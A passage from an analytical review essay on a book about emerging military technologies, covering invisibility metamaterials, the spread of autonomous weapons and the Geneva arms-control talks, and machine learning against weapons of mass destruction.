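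The objection is more convincing when applied to a lone terrorist with a gene-editing kit than to a government that can hire experienced scientists and let them fail for years. Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley say that analysts should shift their attention from lone terrorists to states. Strategic stability mainly concerns relations between states, so their article leaves Kosal's central question open.

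### Hiding from radar, and from everything else

Metamaterials are engineered structures whose fine patterns steer light or other waves in ways that natural materials do not. Kosal and Stayton consider how armed forces might use them to hide people, vehicles, ships and aircraft from detection in part of the infrared spectrum. They argue that success would be a "paradigm shift" in camouflage, and support this with a history of the contest between detection and concealment, especially between radar and stealth aircraft since the Second World War.

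The advantage in that contest has shifted several times. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told the House of Commons that the bomber would always get through. In 1940 a chain of radar stations gave British fighter pilots warning of German raids. The American U-2 spy plane flew too high for Soviet defences to reach until a missile brought one down in 1960. The F-117, whose angled surfaces scattered radar waves away from the receiver, bombed Baghdad in 1991, but a Serbian missile crew shot one down in 1999.

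Kosal and Stayton connect this history to the offence-defence balance, the idea that war becomes more likely when attacking is easier than defending. They conclude that concealment generally harms international peace and that detection helps it. Surprise helps an attacker, and early warning helps a defender, as it did in 1940.

Missile submarines are the obvious exception. In the earlier example, two rivals have 100 three-warhead missiles each, and the attacker can destroy every silo by firing 34. If the victim kept 20 of its missiles on submarines that the attacker could not find, 60 warheads would survive to strike back. Hiding those missiles removes the reason to fire first. A sensor that could track submarines across the oceans would restore that reason, although by the chapter's general rule it should help peace.

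The arms-control agreements of 1972 suggest a better rule for judging concealment. It is dangerous when it hides a build-up or an approaching attack, but can be stabilizing when it protects the means of retaliation. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, one of the chapter's sources, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use concealment that would prevent each other from checking compliance. A companion agreement limited how many missile submarines each could have but did not require either to reveal where they patrolled, so each side could know the size of the other's force without being able to destroy it.

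Kosal and Stayton call metamaterials a threat to the dominant global and regional powers. They expect the largest benefits to go to "revisionist actors", those who want to change the existing order, most of them non-state groups. A small force that cannot survive an open fight has the most to gain from hiding. The chapter's sources on drug smuggling, the US Coast Guard and Iran's small-boat navy suggest the kinds of user they had in mind. But their own history of stealth aircraft gives reason to doubt that revisionist actors will gain the most. Those aircraft required a great deal of money and engineering, and for decades they chiefly benefited the United States, the most powerful state.

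The chapter partly accepts this. It predicts that established powers will probably build a working cloak first and that non-state groups will struggle with the research, at least in the near and middle term. It advises those powers to develop countermeasures alongside the cloak and to limit its spread.

### Why a cloak is hard to build

The abstract contains a physics error that affects how soon metamaterials might matter. It says that they have a high refractive index, "meaning that light 'flows around' the material". The refractive index measures how much a material slows the crests of a light wave; it is 1 in empty space and about 1.5 in glass. A high index does not make light flow around anything, and on its own it usually makes a surface more reflective. Bare glass reflects about 4 per cent of the light that hits it head-on, and silicon, with an index near 3.5, reflects about 30 per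 cent. Metamaterials also do not all have a high index. Crouse (2018) sorts them by their response to electric and magnetic fields, and in one group the index is negative.

John Pendry, David Schurig and David Smith worked out what a cloak needs in *Controlling Electromagnetic Fields* (2006), which is in the chapter's reference list. They imagined stretching space to open a hole in it, and calculated what material would make light behave as if space had that shape. For a hollow sphere with inner radius *a* and outer radius *b*, light travelling around the centre at distance *r* must meet an index of

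*n* = *b*(*r* − *a*) / [*r*(*b* − *a*)].

This index equals 1 at the outer surface and falls to zero at the inner surface. For light heading straight towards the centre, the index is *b*/(*b* − *a*), which is 2 if the outer radius is twice the inner. A cloak's index must therefore vary with position and direction, and it must be lower than that of air for light going around the hidden object.

Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology and nanomaterials for camouflage and stealth applications* defines perfect invisibility as scattering light just as a vacuum would, with no reflection and no shadow. Light that detours around a cloaked object must therefore come out in step with light that went straight. Because the detour is longer, the wave crests must move faster than light does in empty space. This is possible for crests but not for signals, so a cloak of this design works fully at only one frequency.

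That is a serious handicap on a battlefield, where an enemy may be watching with ordinary cameras, heat sensors and radar. In *A viewpoint from photonics on bio-inspired camouflage*, Povinelli first asks what one is trying to hide from. Steering incoming light also does not hide the heat that an engine or a body gives off. No light reaches the inside of a perfect cloak, so the person inside cannot see out.

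The objects hidden in laboratories have been much smaller than a soldier. Sustainable History's *Cloaks of Invisibility* describes a 2011 "invisibility carpet" that hid a bump under etched layers of silicon compounds, making the surface look flat. In 2015 another team, whose work the chapter also cites, hid an object the size of a few biological cells from view in red light.

No army is publicly known to have since fielded a cloak that bends visible light around a person or vehicle. Military research has made more progress with materials that absorb, change or imitate radiation. DSIAC's *Recent Developments in Soldier and Vehicle Signature Management Technologies*, a survey of work since 2018, covers camouflage for several parts of the spectrum at once. *Dynamic graphical control of camouflage color with microwave/infrared stealth* (Yang, Yang and Zhao, 2025) describes a flexible material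 that changes colour while reducing its visibility to radar and infrared sensors, and that could be mass-produced cheaply. These look like steady improvements on existing camouflage, and adding another type of sensor may counter many of them.

### Two ways for a technology to spread

Kosal's slides contrast the Apollo programme with the Kalashnikov rifle under the heading "What is Revolutionary?" Apollo landed people on the Moon six times in about three years, at enormous cost, and when she made the slides nobody had gone back in more than forty years. The rifle, simple and reliable, had reached 55 national armies. At the 2020 workshop she said that when a technology spreads, the state that developed it usually has the first advantage, and others learn over time to adapt it to their own purposes.

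Kosal's two chapters make gene editing look like the rifle and cloaking look like the Apollo program, but a cloak would be easier to use because it would spread as a product rather than a technique. Someone who buys CRISPR materials still has to learn to use them, and would be a long way from a weapon even then. Someone who buys, steals or captures a sheet of advanced camouflage can simply put it on. Non-state groups may struggle to invent a cloak, as Kosal and Stayton say, but still obtain one soon after a factory starts making them.

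Export controls would probably work better on the invisibility cloak than on gene editing, at least while few firms can make the cloak. Restricting gene editing would affect thousands of laboratories that use it for medicine and farming. At the workshop, Kosal gave an example of the harm such restrictions can do. After insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to vehicle bombs in 2006 and 2007, the government limited access to the chemical, although shrapnel had caused most of the casualties. Iraqis needed chlorine to make their drinking water safe, and many died of cholera.

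## Artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons in the book and since

Autonomy in weapons is largely a matter of software, so it can spread through knowledge as well as sales. A government can buy a finished weapon that finds its own targets, and an armed group can learn to add the same ability to a drone it already owns. In her chapter, Sara Schmitt tries to predict who will acquire such weapons. Her choice of countries, data, method and results are behind Springer's paywall, as are the arguments of the chapters on machine learning and logistics. Her title begins "Attempting to Predict", and the caution is justified because autonomous weapons lack most of the features that make a weapon's spread predictable.

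### Why the spread of autonomy is hard to forecast

Armed drones are a much easier case because they are easy to recognise and dozens of countries have tried to get them. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, could therefore compare the countries that sought or obtained them with those that did not in each year from 1994 to 2019. They found that threats such as terrorism explained only part of the pattern. Regime type made no clear difference until 2010, but after that autocracies became more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones, partly because China had started selling them. An analyst who ran the same study in 2010 would have wrongly expected regime type not to matter over the next decade.

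Autonomous weapons have no agreed definition. According to *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views*, from the Harvard Law School programme HLS PILAC, no international legal instrument on armed conflict defines "autonomous weapon" or "artificial intelligence". The number of cases to study depends on the definition. If the term covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action, it includes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire on incoming missiles by itself. The US Navy has had it since 1980, and more than twenty countries have bought it. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon could do at the time.

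Nobody had autonomous weapons under the British definition, so researchers could not use a statistical model to find what their owners have in common. Many had them under the broad definition, but a model based on those owners would mostly predict who buys modern warships.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), avoids the problem by looking separately at how existing systems move, find targets, gather intelligence, work with other machines and monitor their own condition. The weapons it examines include air defences, robotic sentry guns and loitering weapons, which circle over an area until a target appears. This gives a forecaster real cases, but they are hard to count because a drone looks the same after a software update that lets it pick its own targets, and its owner has little reason to announce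 the change.

### Sorting the weapons instead of the countries

Paul O'Neill and two colleagues wrote *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* in 2024 for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The paper rates types of weapon but does not rank countries.

| Class | What it is | Who can get it | Likelihood of spread | Effect if it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
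| Minimum viable product | Home-made, or built from commercial parts | Almost anyone, including armed groups | Highest | Small for each weapon, but serious in large numbers |
| Military off the shelf | Finished military products, including defensive ones | Anyone with enough money | High | Larger, especially in large numbers |
| Boutique | Complex systems built against one kind of target, such as part of a rival's deterrent | The wealthiest states | Low for now | Greatest |

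The scheme needs no list of owners, so the lack of cases matters less, but its ratings are judgements that are difficult to prove wrong. A forecast that a particular country would field a particular weapon by 2030 would be more useful to a planner and much easier to check.

RUSI's headline claim is that the spread of autonomous weapons is inevitable, but this leaves out its own condition that they will spread only where they offer an advantage over what a force already has. In 2024 it thought advanced conventional weapons still had the advantage in many areas. Adoption-capacity theory is mostly about whether a force can afford an innovation and reorganise around it, so RUSI's condition usefully adds the question of whether the force has reason to want it.

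Other forecasters have disagreed about who would benefit. In *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*, Chertoff (2018) expected developing states and the armed groups that fight them to gain significant advantages. Stratfor, a commercial forecasting firm, expected the global powers to lead, especially those able to test their systems in other people's wars. It expected smaller countries to get less use from the technology at first. Austin Wyatt's 2022 book on the subject, reviewed in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion*, focuses on regional middle powers, which most scholars had neglected in favour of the United States and China.

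### Who has used autonomy in war

So far, middle powers have been at least as prominent as great powers in using autonomous weapons. In its 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used the Israeli Harop, a loitering weapon that can home in on radar signals by itself or attack a target its operator chooses. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces allied with Libya's recognised government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether any of the drones had picked its own target.

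The war in Ukraine gave both sides a strong reason to want more autonomy, because jamming cuts the radio link between a small drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. Manufacturers responded with software that locks on to the image of a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. In 2025 the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits with this kind of software.

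A person still picks the target, so these drones fall outside most definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. Enabling them to pick their own targets would mainly require a change of software, since a program that can follow a tank can be extended to look for one. Doing that reliably, without attacking a tractor or an ambulance, is considerably harder.

The war in Ukraine supports RUSI's warning about simple weapons in large numbers. It also supports RUSI's emphasis on advantage, since jamming created a need that hardly existed before. Stratfor was partly right, because Western firms used Ukraine as a testing ground and collected battlefield data there to train their systems, but Ukraine did not have to wait for the great powers to finish.

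The boundary between RUSI's classes has held up less well. RUSI had associated attacks on a rival's deterrent with boutique systems, which few states can afford. On 1 June 2025, however, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks hidden deep inside Russia and hit bombers that form part of Russia's nuclear forces. Pilots flew the drones remotely, and the service said that software could take over if a drone lost its signal.

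There is much less evidence that armed groups use autonomous targeting. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial drones over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, but people flew the drones remotely. A group that can already hit its targets this way gains little from autonomy until its enemy starts jamming the drones' radio links.

Some of the most contested military AI identifies targets rather than attacking them. *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes the heavy criticism of Israel for using AI to identify alleged members of Hamas. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that one system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined each target independently.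 A study of the spread of autonomous weapons would leave Lavender out because an officer approves each strike, although 20 seconds may be too little time for the officer to review the target properly.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms thought to be excessively cruel or indiscriminate. By 2020 Human Rights Watch had counted eight meetings there and 97 countries that had publicly stated their views. The forum works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Human Rights Watch therefore preferred a separate treaty, like the one that banned anti-personnel mines.

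The same forum had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army used them in war. That was an easier case, because governments saw little military need for such lasers. Sauer argues that autonomy is harder to regulate because there is no single object to ban, so negotiators have to find new language for an obligation to keep meaningful human control, and because armed forces are reluctant to give up the advantages they expect. Governments also face a familiar security dilemma. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* describes the United States, Russia and others speeding up their work, each arguing that it must do so before its adversaries gain a lead.

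In November 2023, governments asked a group of experts to work out, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that on 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. They did not decide whether the text will be binding. According to the same article, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

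Even a binding rule might restrain states less than the mine treaty did, because a government that had promised to keep a person in control of each attack could break that promise with little delay, perhaps just by changing a setting.

GovAI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Need to be Regulated* proposes limiting the spread of these weapons by preventing people from copying the software, keeping some kinds of it from the public and restricting transfers of sophisticated hardware. Hardware controls could slow the spread of boutique weapons, which few firms can make. They would do little to slow the spread of cheap drones, because anyone can download software that recognises vehicles in a video, and much of that software has peaceful uses.

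### Machine learning against weapons of mass destruction

*Machine Learning in the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Fight* (Exline, 2020), another chapter in the book, discusses how AI might help find weapons. Peter Exline finished a doctorate in nuclear engineering at Georgia Tech in 2019, with a dissertation on foils that become radioactive when neutrons strike them and so can reveal nuclear material without a power supply. By May 2024, he was an Army colonel directing the J10 office of US Special Operations Command (Kosal, 2024). The command had taken over coordinating the Pentagon's work against WMD in 2017, the year the Georgia Tech fellows briefed its leaders.

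Since then, researchers at a US government laboratory in Washington state have used machine learning to monitor materials that could go into nuclear weapons, according to PNNL (2023). *Finding Data in the Drift*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes research on predicting chemical hazards to help commanders decide where to move troops after a chemical attack.

*Using Knowledge Graphs to Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Mariner, Lippa and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a company's purchase of a machine. The system also contains a formal description of the steps that lead to a weapon, so a computer can connect scattered purchases, people and sites to one of those steps. An analyst reading one report at a time might miss the connection.

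Such a system can record what somebody bought much more easily than why they bought it. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to import were for uranium centrifuges, but they were for artillery rockets. The agencies' facts about the purchase were largely correct. A graph containing the same facts and the same assumption about what such tubes are for could have repeated the mistake.

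Rarity also makes weapons programmes hard to detect. If one shipment in 100,000 is part of a weapons programme, software that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent ones will still raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real discovery. Secret weapons programmes are also too few, and too different from one another, to provide much training data. Schmitt's subject has the same shortage of cases.

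AI may also help people who want chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *The New CBRN Paradigm*, from the US defence information centre HDIAC, predicts that AI's effect on defence against these weapons will depend on who exploits it first. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) tried to be more exact. They spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists about each stage of weapons development over the next five to ten years, for a study funded by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

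Bajema and Zarka argue that AI can help directly only where someone has turned part of the work into data or automated it, as biologists have done with the genomes of pathogens. Much of the work on a nuclear weapon remains physical, so they expect AI to make existing nuclear programmes more efficient without enabling newcomers to build weapons. They foresee new efficiencies but "old hurdles" for biological weapons, and incremental gains for chemical ones. They also ask why anyone would choose such weapons, since a group with more ability does not necessarily have more desire to use it.

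An experiment published in 2022 fits their view of chemical weapons. Researchers at a small American drug company took a program designed to avoid toxic molecules and changed it to search for them. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and some that it predicted would be deadlier. The researchers made none of them. A list of molecules would save a weapons maker some design work, but they would still have to obtain the ingredients, synthesize the chemical and find a way to deliver it.

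The evidence on biology is less reassuring. Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley's case against easy gene-edited weapons relied on practical skill that written instructions cannot teach. In the Virology Capabilities Test of April 2025, Götting and colleagues asked questions that call for this kind of skill, about what had gone wrong in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 per cent of the expert virologists, who each answered questions in their own speciality. Answering a question is easier than growing a virus, so the result does not establish that a novice with o3 could make a weapon. But models have improved a great deal since, and a five-to-ten-year forecast based on specialists' opinions from 2024 and 2025 may already underestimate the value of advice. The forecast's argument about materials and equipment should last longer.

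### Protecting helicopters and moving supplies

T. Christopher Petty, an Army colonel, expected AI to help the United States keep its military lead. He argued that Russia, China and armed groups in the Middle East were eroding the advantage the US Army had shown in the Gulf War, which he called the Army's last disruptive innovation. He thought the next one would come from investing in nanotechnology, quantum computing and AI and using them in systems that protect Army aircraft. His sources include work on graphene sensors that detect heat without needing to be cooled and on nanomaterials that stop bullets.

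Petty cites Christensen but uses his idea almost in reverse. In Christensen's account, disruption usually hurts the leading firm, and a better-protected helicopter would count as a sustaining innovation. In an article Petty also cites, Gautam Mukunda applies the theory to the Royal Navy in the First World War, which was the strongest in the world but slow to counter German submarine attacks on merchant ships.

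In February 2024 the Army cancelled its planned scout helicopter, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, after spending about $2 billion. General Randy George, the chief of staff, said the war in Ukraine had shown that aerial reconnaissance had fundamentally changed, as sensors and weapons on uncrewed aircraft became cheaper and more widespread. The Army kept its other helicopters, which still need the protection Petty wanted, but for one important mission it chose to risk fewer crews. CSIS expects future wars to look more like the contest of measure and countermeasure in Ukraine than like Desert Storm, Petty's model.

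Stanley-Lockman returned to a hope American planners had in the 1990s for a "revolution in military logistics", in which good information would replace huge stockpiles. They had seen the need in the Gulf War, when the military shipped about 40,000 containers to the region and had to open more than half to find out what was inside. *Logistics Transformation*, a later study of the US Army, called the effort a "stalled process" and looked for the causes in doctrine and organisation as well as in systems.

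Maintenance is a fair test of what AI has added. Sensors on a vehicle record heat, vibration and wear, and software estimates when a part will fail, so mechanics can replace it beforehand and units can carry fewer spares. This has been Pentagon policy since at least 2007. In December 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the armed services had made limited progress and did not consistently track whether the predictions saved money or kept more equipment working.
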